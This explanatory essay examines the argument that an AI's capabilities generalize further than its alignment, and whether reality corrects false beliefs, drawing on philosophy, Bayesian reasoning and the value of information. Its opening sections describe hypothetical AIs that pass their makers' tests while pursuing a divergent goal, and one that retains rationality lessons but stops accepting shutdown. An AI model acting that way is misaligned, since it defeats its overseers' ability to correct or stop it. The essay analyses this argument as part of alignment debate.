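# False beliefs that reality never corrects

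## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence whose aims match those its makers intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about what happens when an AI meets situations unlike any it learned from. The *capabilities-generalize-further argument* holds that its skills and accurate beliefs will carry over to new situations better than the intended aims will, so a very capable AI could end up competently pursuing something nobody asked for. The argument rests on a claim about learning in general, which applies to apes and people as much as to computers. The claim is that reality corrects false beliefs, because predictions and actions based on them fail, but does not correct wrong values in the same way.

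The best-known wording comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least a human's breadth of ability, would by default kill everyone. In item 21, Yudkowsky writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." He argues that reality does not correct a choice of goal in this way. There is roughly one answer to what the environment is really like, but there are endlessly many consistent answers to what to want, and a system can behave as its makers wish on every case they test while its goal departs from theirs on the cases they never tried. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

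The argument depends on what the metaphor "hits back" means. A *belief* here is a state that represents the world as being some way and can guide prediction or action. An AI model has a belief when its answers, reasoning and behaviour fit such a state. *Correction* is a change in a belief towards the truth, caused by the consequences of holding it. Yudkowsky has in mind the correction of both single wrong beliefs and a broken "belief-updater", a faulty way of forming beliefs. A broken updater produces bad predictions in every domain until training measures the errors and adjusts the process that causes them.

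Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares made the same point in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Good capabilities, he wrote, form "something like an attractor well", a hollow into which a ball rolls from almost any starting point. He argued that an AI learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different kinds of training, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. But the AI's goal is a "free parameter", which the well doesn't determine. Soares sees no comparably strong well that would draw the goal towards what people want.

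Soares illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about an invented company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations. OpenMind teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, discourages it from strip-mining in Minecraft, and finds that it answers moral questions well. It also trains the AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. When the AI's abilities then increase sharply, it retains this last lesson but not the one about accepting shutdown. Soares treats wishful thinking, but not reluctance to be switched off, as an error that further learning keeps correcting.

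### The argument in four premises

Neither author numbers the steps. Laid out in order, they come to this:

1. False beliefs cause failures. An agent that predicts or acts on a false belief does worse than it would have done with a true one.
2. Learning removes what causes failures. Whatever process shapes the agent weakens the states that led to bad results and strengthens those that led to good ones.
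3. One accurate picture of the world serves almost any goal. Agents that want quite different things therefore need much the same beliefs.
4. Nothing comparable pulls goals towards the intended ones. An agent with the wrong goal can predict and plan as well as an agent with the right one.

It follows, if the premises hold, that an AI's beliefs and skills will stay good in new situations where its aims go astray.

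Yudkowsky supports the premise that one picture of the world can serve many goals with a thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. He supposes that an alien credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, because they could use what they already know about steel, wire and factories, even though nobody learned it out of a love of paperclips.

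Yudkowsky and Soares restated the contrast between goals and beliefs in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the work of a mind into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcome. Any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, never plaid. Two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war will agree about much of the terrain but steer towards opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is either wasteful by its own standards or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, a scale of how much it values each outcome. Observers can check the probabilities against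 events, but the theorem allows any utility function.

Premises 1 and 2 are the half of the argument under test. Their defenders rely on the connections between facts, rather than assuming that each false belief is punished separately. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a developer might get a young, limited model to believe in a flat Earth by giving it only flat-Earthers' accounts. The error would become harder to maintain as the model got better at prediction, because the Earth's roundness affects how ships drop below the horizon and the lengths of shadows, which Eratosthenes used to work out its circumference in antiquity. Even small discrepancies can expose an error, as when a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein see that Newton's physics was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a civilization with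 a deep understanding of minds could probably build an excellent predictor with one fixed false belief, but they doubt that anyone could do it with today's methods.

### What does the correcting

Yudkowsky mainly has two processes in mind, natural selection and the training of AI models. One can add a third, the agent's own experience, which works within a single life. The three processes reward different things, and none rewards truth as such.

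Natural selection works on individuals that differ in heritable ways, some of which lead to more surviving offspring. It favours traits that increase *inclusive genetic fitness*, an individual's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. Beliefs affect this success only through behaviour. An ape that overestimates the strength of a branch may fall and die, and if the tendency to overestimate branches runs in families, fewer apes in later generations will have it. Over many lifetimes, selection changes the mechanisms a species uses to form beliefs, but it doesn't correct an individual's particular beliefs, which depend on those mechanisms.

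Natural selection is also the argument's standard example of goals diverging from what was selected for. Selection favoured our ancestors only for their fitness, but, as Soares observes, they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. They also went to the Moon, although skill at rocketry had never helped apes leave more offspring. In Soares's view, clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs but don't want to give up enjoying a good meal in favour of calculating its effect on their fitness.

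Training takes the place of selection in an AI model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model predicts passages of existing text. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent works out how a small change in each number would have improved the predictions, and adjusts the numbers accordingly. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training material.

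The choice of score matters. Suppose that developers rewarded a model in simple proportion to the probability it gave to whatever actually came next, and that one continuation has an 80 per cent chance. An honest report of 80 and 20 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares, who use this example, print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A false claim of complete certainty earns 0.8, so the rule would teach overconfidence. Developers therefore use the logarithm of the probability. If an event has probability *p* and the model reports *q*, its expected score is

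*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. With natural logarithms, the honest report of 80 per cent now averages about −0.50, a report of 99 per cent about −0.93, and a claim of certainty risks an infinite penalty. This is the precise sense in which prediction has an objective standard, and Yudkowsky and Soares lean on it when they write that accuracy converges and steering does not.

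However, the standard applies to predicting text. If most writers repeat a mistake about some historical event, a model scores well by predicting the mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained this way would produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. Its clearest example is a fact that can't be inferred from any pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

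After pretraining, developers train the model with *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers or actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. It learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The reward comes from one of two main sources, both defined in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model to imitate those preferences and assign the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, common in mathematics and programming, a program checks the answer against the correct one and typically awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

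Human feedback scores approval. Yudkowsky argues in item 20 of the MIRI essay that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn those errors too. Verified reward scores only the final answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training therefore reinforces any line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound proof. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore one that admits its uncertainty.

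Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school. Most readers will picture this kind of correction, by an agent's own experience, when they hear that reality hits back. The agent expects something, acts, sees what happens and revises. It finds out how far the outcome differed from its expectation and how well the outcome suited its purposes. An AI can learn this way when further training changes its internal numbers, or within a single task, when it runs code, reads the error message and tries something else.

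Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect learning from experience to overtake learning from human text. They contrast rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without waiting for its results, with "grounded" rewards that measure the results themselves. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. They suggest that an AI that had learned only from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. In their account, people moved past each way of thinking by testing hypotheses with experiments and revising their principles to fit the results, and a machine confined to human opinion would only repeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares also recognize that this kind of experience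 takes effort, since a physicist has to plan an experiment and may find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

Reality corrects some beliefs much faster than others. Someone going downstairs in the dark believes there is one more step. Their foot lands hard on the level floor, and they drop the belief before the next stride. The same person believes that a certain faint star has four planets, when it has five. Unless they take up astronomy or enter a quiz, nothing they predict or do depends on the number, so they can keep the mistaken belief for life without harm.

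The belief about the star is an *idle belief*, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to anything its holder does. Other false beliefs guide action and may still last. Some concern rare events, such as a flood that comes once in several lifetimes, or an *untried option*, an action whose results the learner never sees because it never takes that action. A *superstition* can persist because a ritual happened to coincide with good luck. A similar fault in machines is *causal confusion*, where a policy relies on a feature that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it. *Self-serving beliefs* may benefit their holder by being false, for instance by lifting the holder's mood or making a boast more convincing. People also protect some beliefs because the beliefs are pleasant or shared by friends, when being wrong does them almost no harm. Each of these is a candidate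 *blind spot*: a false or missing belief that its holder's ordinary experience does not correct. A real blind spot would be an exception to premise 1 or premise 2. Whether it would also weaken the conclusion about AI depends partly on whether a capable system would find and repair the fault, which the argument's critics and defenders dispute.

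## What has to happen before reality corrects a belief

The person on the dark stairs gives up the belief in one more step so fast because five things happen in quick succession. The belief affects how they step. They reach the bottom of the stairs, the one place where it leads them wrong. They feel the floor. Nothing else they believe would explain the jolt so well, so they blame the right belief, and what they believe instead, that the stairs have ended, is true. Put generally, reality corrects a false belief only if:

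1. the belief changes something that its holder predicts or does;
2. a situation arises in which that prediction or action fails;
3. the result reaches the holder;
4. the holder blames the error on that belief and not on another;
5. the holder then moves towards the truth.

If any step fails, a person can go on holding a false belief. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Alvin Plantinga (2000) imagines a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch or a demon. They believe that one witch is good to eat and that another will eat them if it gets the chance. As long as they attribute the right properties to the right things, their belief in witches doesn't change what they eat or what they flee from.

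Other beliefs would guide action if the occasion arose. A hotel guest thinks the door at the end of the corridor is the fire exit, when it is a linen cupboard. The guest would run to it in a fire, but there is no fire, and the guest checks out still believing it. Sometimes the occasion does arise, but someone else experiences the result. A man tells a tourist that the station is to the left, when it is to the right. The tourist misses a train but never comes back to complain, so the man will send the next tourist the same way.

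Even a failure that everyone can see may not correct a belief. *When Rituals Fail*, a paper on how people explain such failures, gives the example of villagers whose rain ritual brings no rain. They may decide that someone has broken a taboo, or that the ritual was not pure enough. Such explanations seldom protect a belief completely. *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers* reports that belief rose more after successful prayers than it fell after failed ones, though most believers did give failures some weight.

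People can also revise a mistaken belief and still end up wrong. In *How to never be wrong* (2018), the psychologist Samuel Gershman recounts that some children who think the Earth is flat conclude, when they hear it is round, that it is a flat disk.

The examples of the witches and the fire exit are exceptions to the premise that false beliefs cause failures. In the examples of the wrong directions and the rain ritual, the false beliefs do cause failures, but learning doesn't remove the cause.

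### Why no test isolates one belief

People can easily blame the wrong belief for a failed prediction, because a belief on its own predicts very little. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher working around 1900, made this point about experiments. A physicist can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by adding other assumptions, such as how the instruments work or what else is nearby. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which.

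The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. In the nineteenth century, some physicists held that light was a stream of particles, which implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Others held that it was a wave, which implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light travelled faster in air. Duhem argued that this refuted the whole system that Newton and his successors had built around the particle hypothesis, but not the hypothesis itself. Physicists could have kept the hypothesis by changing their assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

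The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, may give up the belief, or may decide instead that they are on a different street, that they were wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine thought a person could hold on to any belief by changing enough others, but that people prefer to change few beliefs, and to change the ones that matter least to the rest. If he was right, a false belief will be especially hard to remove when many others depend on it.

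Nineteenth-century astronomers faced Duhem's problem twice. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier again proposed a new planet, which was called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and according to Gershman, Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general relativity eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

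Yudkowsky and Soares cite this anomaly to show how a small discrepancy can expose a false theory. It eventually did, but first it led competent people with the right data to believe in a planet that didn't exist.

### Dividing the blame

Gershman divides up the blame using *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. An agent begins with a *prior*, the probability it gives to a belief before seeing the evidence. The rule then shifts probability towards the possibilities that made the evidence likely.

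Suppose a walker is 90 per cent sure that a village lies to the north and 80 per cent sure that their compass works, and that the two are independent. They follow the compass north for two hours and find no village. For simplicity, assume that they would certainly have found it if both beliefs were true, and certainly not if either was false.

| Possibility | Before the walk | Chance of finding no village | After the walk |
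|---|---|---|---|
| Village to the north, compass works | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Village to the north, compass broken | 0.18 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Village elsewhere, compass works | 0.08 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Village elsewhere, compass broken | 0.02 | 1 | 0.07 |

The walk eliminates the first possibility. The other three had a combined probability of 0.28, so dividing each by 0.28 makes them add up to 1. The walker's confidence in the village falls from 0.9 to 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.64. Confidence in the compass drops much further, from 0.8 to 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.29. In general, if *h* is the central belief, *a* the helper assumption and *d* the disappointing observation,

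P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* | *h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*a* | *h*) P(*h*)),

where the upright bar means "given". Gershman takes this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens.

The walker has reasoned correctly and has no wish to protect the belief. Yet if the village is to the south, they still think a false belief is more likely than not to be true. The outcome depends heavily on the helper assumption. If the walker had been 99 per cent sure of the compass, their confidence in the belief would have fallen to about 8 per cent.

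A second failed walk with the same compass leaves the walker's confidence at 0.64, because after the first failure every remaining possibility implies that the second walk will fail too. If the walker then fails with a new compass, which also has an 80 per cent chance of working, their confidence falls to about 0.26. A further failure with a third compass lowers it to about 0.07.

This arithmetic supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about connected facts. Ships on the horizon and the lengths of shadows both count against a flat Earth, and a believer would need a different excuse for each. Gershman cites a study by Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker that found a similar pattern in stereotypes. People revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many members of the group than when they were concentrated in a few, whom people could dismiss as exceptions.

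It also helps to test the helper assumption directly. If the walker checks the compass against the sun and it works, the belief about the village is refuted. If the compass is broken, their confidence returns to 0.9. James Chadwick settled a physics dispute in much the same way in the 1920s. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which indicated that bombarded atoms were emitting particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been there.

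The calculation relies on the generous assumption that a broken compass would certainly make the walker miss the village. If broken compasses were usually only a little off, and caused a miss one time in ten, confidence in the village would fall to about 0.15. A belief is therefore safest when its holder can find an excuse that fully accounts for the failure. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories tend to supply such excuses, because people consider few alternative explanations at a time and expect causes to work reliably. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The evidence that people consider few explanations at a time is more mixed.

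Gershman and three colleagues tested the prediction about blame more directly. Their subjects chose between two mines, each yielding gold or rocks with a fixed probability. In one condition, subjects heard that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and in the other that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Subjects learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, where they could blame the bandit. But overall they also learned more from good results than from bad ones, which may reflect temperament or a wish to think well of their choices. Gershman accepts that motive could explain many cases of stubborn belief, and he leaves open whether people reason as his model describes.

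The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that such calculations don't solve Duhem's problem, because they don't show which hypothesis deserves the blame. She has a point, since the walker's figures follow from the priors and the formula doesn't make those priors reasonable. But to explain how a false belief can survive, the model needs only priors that someone might actually have.

The processes that correct beliefs differ in how precisely they target the source of an error. When an ape dies because it misjudged a branch, its good judgement about fruit and leopards is lost too. Selection can separate the bad tendency from the good ones only across many apes with different combinations of them. Gradient descent is much more precise, because it computes a separate adjustment for each number inside an AI model. But those numbers don't correspond one to one with beliefs, so an adjustment can improve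 a prediction without removing the false belief behind it.

### Actions test beliefs and desires together

A prediction can fail whatever its maker wants, but an action's success depends on the actor's desires as well as their beliefs. This adds another way for an error to escape notice. Plantinga uses this to argue that people who think the human mind evolved without divine guidance have no good reason to trust it, because natural selection acts on behaviour, and many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same behaviour.

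Plantinga's best-known example, quoted in *new draft plantinga paper* (Law, 2009), is Paul, a prehistoric hominid. A hungry tiger approaches and Paul runs away, which saves him in each of the following cases. Perhaps he would love to be eaten, but runs off to find a better prospect because he doubts that this tiger will eat him. Perhaps he thinks the tiger is a big, friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes that the best way to pet it is to run away. Or he may think the tiger is a familiar illusion, and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it to keep his weight down.

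A single encounter like this doesn't correct beliefs any better than goals. Paul behaves well in front of the tiger with wrong beliefs, much as Yudkowsky's AI behaves well in its makers' tests with a wrong goal. If reality corrects beliefs more thoroughly than goals, the difference must come from many actions in different circumstances.

Law grants that evolution might pair one false belief with a desire that makes it harmless, but denies that it could do the same for an unreliable way of forming beliefs. He imagines a hominid that always expects the opposite of what it has observed. It sees that hominids who eat go on living, and concludes that eating will kill it. It wants to die, so it eats and survives. Next it sees that those who hunt get food, and concludes that food comes to those who don't. It still wants to die and still thinks that food is deadly, so it stays at home to get some,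 and starves.

According to Law, no set of desires would rescue this hominid, because a desire that makes one of its conclusions harmless will make another fatal. Evolution also can't prepare desires for conclusions that nobody has yet drawn. His case is weaker for perception. He describes foragers who get safely along a ledge and past a snake because they see a white line leading to a little man with a stick for tickling them. If they next have to bridge a gap with a tree trunk to reach the food, the same illusion sends them over the edge. But this example rules out only one illusion. Law admits that he has tried and failed to think of a distorted form of perception that would keep working, and he challenges his opponents to produce one.

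Plantinga's example of a tribe that believes everything is a witch comes close to meeting the challenge. The tribe makes the same mistake about everything, so a change of circumstances doesn't expose it. One could object that its beliefs are accurate in a loose sense, since the tribe knows which things are edible and which are dangerous. Plantinga replies that the tribe might also have no concept of properties such as redness, and think that red things possess a certain witch. All its beliefs would then be false even in the loose sense, and it would behave just as before.

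However, this scheme works only because it keeps every distinction the true one makes. When two things differ in a way that matters to the tribe, its beliefs about them differ too. The example still shows, as Plantinga intended, that successful behaviour doesn't guarantee true beliefs. But it gives little reason to expect the tribe to hunt or build worse than people who had never heard of witches.

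Such a scheme would also have to arise in the first place. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that selection can act only on variants that exist. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that our ancestors had a ready supply of well-organized witch beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, add that bacteria thrive without beliefs, but a species that has come to rely on beliefs needs them to be roughly true, just as a bird that has come to rely on flight needs its wings. A hominid who thinks a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not it is, but will benefit only if it is.

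Together, the replies support reliable ways of forming beliefs better than they support any particular belief. A bad method does harm when people use it in varied circumstances, and perhaps for varied goals. But a single false belief may still combine with a desire to produce successful action, or it may make no difference.

### Predicting text and getting results

A language model in pretraining meets several of the five conditions more reliably than a person does. Every passage tests its predictions, and the next word always shows whether they were right. Even the number of planets around a faint star affects the model's score if the training text mentions it. The model is weakest on the fifth condition, because training corrects it towards the text, including any mistakes the writers share.

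A language model may favour correct answers over scattered mistakes because correct answers follow one rule, but this advantage can disappear when the mistakes follow a rule too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments with small models trained from scratch on texts that contained both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million adjustable numbers gave the correct answer 59 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the advantage vanished at every model size tested. The correct answer received between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, and the paper attributes the shortfall from 50 per cent to the lengths of the answers. The texts were artificial and the models were tiny by current standards, but the results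 suggest that a text predictor is more likely to absorb a mistake that many writers make in the same way than one writer's slip.

An agent whose reward depends only on results has different weaknesses. Suppose most woodworking manuals give too short a drying time for a certain glue. A text predictor does best on the next manual by repeating the printed time. An agent that builds chairs, and earns a reward only if they hold, does better by waiting longer. If the printed time were too long instead, the chairs would hold anyway, and the agent might never discover that it could have finished sooner. It also learns nothing about faint stars from building chairs. When a chair collapses, the agent still has to work out whether the cause was the glue, the wood or the way it cut the joint.

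## Idle beliefs that never bear on action

An agent that builds chairs could be wrong about every faint star, and its chairs would be just as sturdy. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s, described beliefs as maps "by which we steer". The philosopher Neil Levy borrows the phrase in *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024) to explain the purpose of beliefs, since people need an accurate picture of the world to get what they want. But just as a map can be wrong about a valley its owner never enters, a person can hold a false belief that never affects what they do, and it won't stop them from getting what they want.

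A false belief is *idle*, for a given person and range of situations, if believing the truth instead would not change what the person does in any of those situations. The belief that a star has four planets, when it has five, is idle in most people's ordinary lives, but not if the range includes an astronomy quiz. Hardly any belief is idle in every possible situation, so it matters which situations we have in mind.

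The hotel guest's mistake about the fire exit is untested rather than idle, because the guest would need to be right in a fire.

Some false beliefs affect what people do, but the results don't depend on whether the beliefs are true. Suppose a man and all his friends think that a medieval king was murdered. He says so at dinner, and they warm to him. If he thought the king had died of a fever, he would say that instead, and they would argue with him. His belief isn't idle, since it changes what he says, but his friends would react the same way however the king had died, so their reactions can only push him towards their opinion.

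People also claim to believe things they don't. Levy describes an experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, although the crowd in it was plainly smaller. Levy thinks they were expressing support for Trump rather than reporting what they saw.

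Other people give false answers to surveys for fun. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer* (2026), Levy reports that he and his colleagues made up a theory that the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who endorsed it, 68 per cent also said that man-made global warming was a hoax, compared with 14 per cent of the 940 who rejected it. Very credulous people would also say yes to both, so these figures don't show that the respondents were joking. A better check comes from a study of reports that 4 per cent of Americans were swallowing bleach to ward off COVID-19. When the researchers removed people who had clicked by accident, swallowed a cleaning product by mistake or made impossible claims, such as having already died of a heart attack, none of the reported cases remained.

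### What free evidence is worth

Whether a belief is idle is closely related to whether it is worth checking. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. The British statistician I. J. Good published the standard result about it in 1967. Ramsey had already sketched a version in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931.

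Suppose an agent has to choose an act *a*, whose payoff *u*(*a*, *h*) depends on which hypothesis *h* is true. Before choosing, it can make a free observation that will have some result *e*. Write P(*h*, *e*) for the probability that *h* is true and the result is *e*. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*).

If it looks first, it can expect

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*).

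Here Σ means "add up over" and max means "take the best". The two expressions differ only in the order of the first two operations. An agent that acts now must pick one act for every possible result, whereas an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that sets taxes. If it can choose the best scheme for each state, it will raise the nation's total income at least as much as it could with a single national scheme. The two figures are equal when one act is best whatever the observation shows, just as a national scheme would do equally well if it were the best one for every state.

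A traveller reaches a bridge that is sound with probability 0.95. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is sound and −100 if it isn't, and a detour is worth 0. Without an inspection, crossing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the traveller crosses. After a perfect inspection, they would cross if the bridge was sound and take the detour if it wasn't, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. The inspection is therefore worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. A second traveller is going the other way and would waste an hour by crossing even a sound bridge. They won't cross whatever an inspector finds, so the inspection is worth nothing to them, and any false belief they have about the bridge's soundness is idle.

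Even the first traveller can get useless evidence. They should cross if they are more than about 91 per cent sure that the bridge is sound. Suppose a villager, who is right about bridges 60 per cent of the time, says that this one is rotten. The traveller's confidence falls from 95 to about 93 per cent, so they still cross, just as they would if the villager had said that the bridge was sound.

However, evidence can seem worthless to someone whose belief is not idle. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that an observation has no value to an agent who is already certain of the result. A third traveller is wrongly certain that the bridge is sound. They expect an inspection to tell them nothing, so they walk out onto rotten planks without waiting for one. Good's theorem measures the value of evidence by the agent's own probabilities, but whether a belief is idle depends on what the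 agent would have done if they had believed the truth.

The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't change the thing observed. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler problem, in which a glance at an unmarked clock predictably misleads. The clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions, and a glance reveals its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so they think an even number is more likely. They would make the opposite mistake if the hand were at 52. Suppose they are offered bets on odd and even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, they would refuse both, but after a glance they would buy the losing one. Philosophers dispute whether a glance works like this, since a viewer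 who knew exactly what they had learned could work out where the hand was. Neither problem arises in the bridge example.

### Beliefs that people don't act on

The second traveller's belief is idle because the bridge doesn't matter to them. But people also fail to act on beliefs about things that should matter to them a great deal. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (1997) explains some of these failures by distinguishing two ways of holding a belief. People treat an *intuitive belief* as fact and use it freely in reasoning. They hold a *reflective belief* inside another belief that gives them a reason to accept it, such as "my teacher says that…".

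Sperber imagines a girl, Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns. Lisa had thought that "Sun" was the name of a single object. She trusts the teacher, will repeat the claim and can infer that there are many suns, but she doesn't know what a sun is. A boy, Bob, learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, and he accepts that this must be true, whatever it means. Sperber thinks reasoning freely from half-understood claims would be risky, because people might contradict themselves without noticing.

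Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* proposes testing beliefs like Bob's by asking what they lead you to expect. Someone who knows the strength of gravity and believes a building is 120 metres tall can expect a bowling ball dropped from the roof to hit the ground about five seconds later. A student who has learned from a professor that some novelist is a "post-utopian" may expect nothing in particular from the novels. This test finds beliefs with little content, but many idle beliefs would pass it. For example, the person who thinks the star has four planets expects a good enough telescope to show four.

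A reflective belief need not be idle either. You might believe that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 only because a railway employee told you so, but if the employee was wrong, you will find out when you try to catch the train.

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen draws a sharper distinction between *factual belief* and *religious credence*. He holds that a factual belief guides action whenever its subject is relevant. His beliefs about Napoleon don't usually affect how he orders pizza, but they would if the shop offered a discount for Napoleon trivia. Religious credence, on his account, guides people in religious settings and largely stops doing so elsewhere. One of his examples is the Vezo of Madagascar, studied by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris. The Vezo treat their ancestors as present and powerful when they build tombs or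 interpret dreams, but in other contexts they treat death as total annihilation. If Van Leeuwen is right, a false credence can escape correction even when its subject matters, because its holder has stopped using it.

Levy disagrees, arguing in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) that people also apply ordinary factual beliefs in some contexts and not others, and that supernatural beliefs often affect behaviour well outside religious settings. He later attributed much of the inconsistency to poor understanding. For example, people who have studied evolution at college still tend to reason in ways that conflict with it. They believe that all life has a common ancestor, but they took this on trust and don't know what follows from it. Joseph Sommer, in *In the Mind or in the World?* (2026), suggests that beliefs differ mainly in where the evidence for them lies. Evidence about the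 contents of a fridge is close at hand, but evidence about politics is scattered, and so are the occasions that would remind people to act on their political beliefs.

Believers who pray for healing usually see a doctor too. In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), Van Leeuwen takes this as a sign that they don't factually believe that prayer heals. Eric Schwitzgebel, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the simpler possibility that they believe it but aren't certain. Someone who was 75 per cent sure that prayer heals would still have good reason to see a doctor. Schwitzgebel accepts that some people do treat their religion as Van Leeuwen describes, such as those who recite the Passover story at a Seder and readily say elsewhere that it isn't history. But he expects most people who say that God made the Earth recently to reject the scientific account. They would have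 no need to reject it if their religious and factual pictures of the world were as separate as Van Leeuwen thinks.

How easily such beliefs could be corrected depends on which explanation is right. If people fail to apply a belief because they understand it poorly, learning more about the subject should connect it to their other beliefs and expose any error. If they hold it with a different attitude, they could become experts and still keep it out of their practical reasoning. Levy's evolution example favours the first explanation for science, but the Vezo case is harder to explain that way.

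The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier applies Sperber's distinction to rumours. In a passage quoted in the online notes *reflective vs intuitive belief*, he argues that people hold most false rumours reflectively, because holding them intuitively would have much more serious consequences. A common example is "Pizzagate", the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington, D.C. Levy estimates that, if the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive of the restaurant, including thousands of gun owners and quite a few police officers. Almost none of them tried to rescue anyone. In December 2016 one man drove there with a rifle, searched the building, found no captive children and surrendered to the police.

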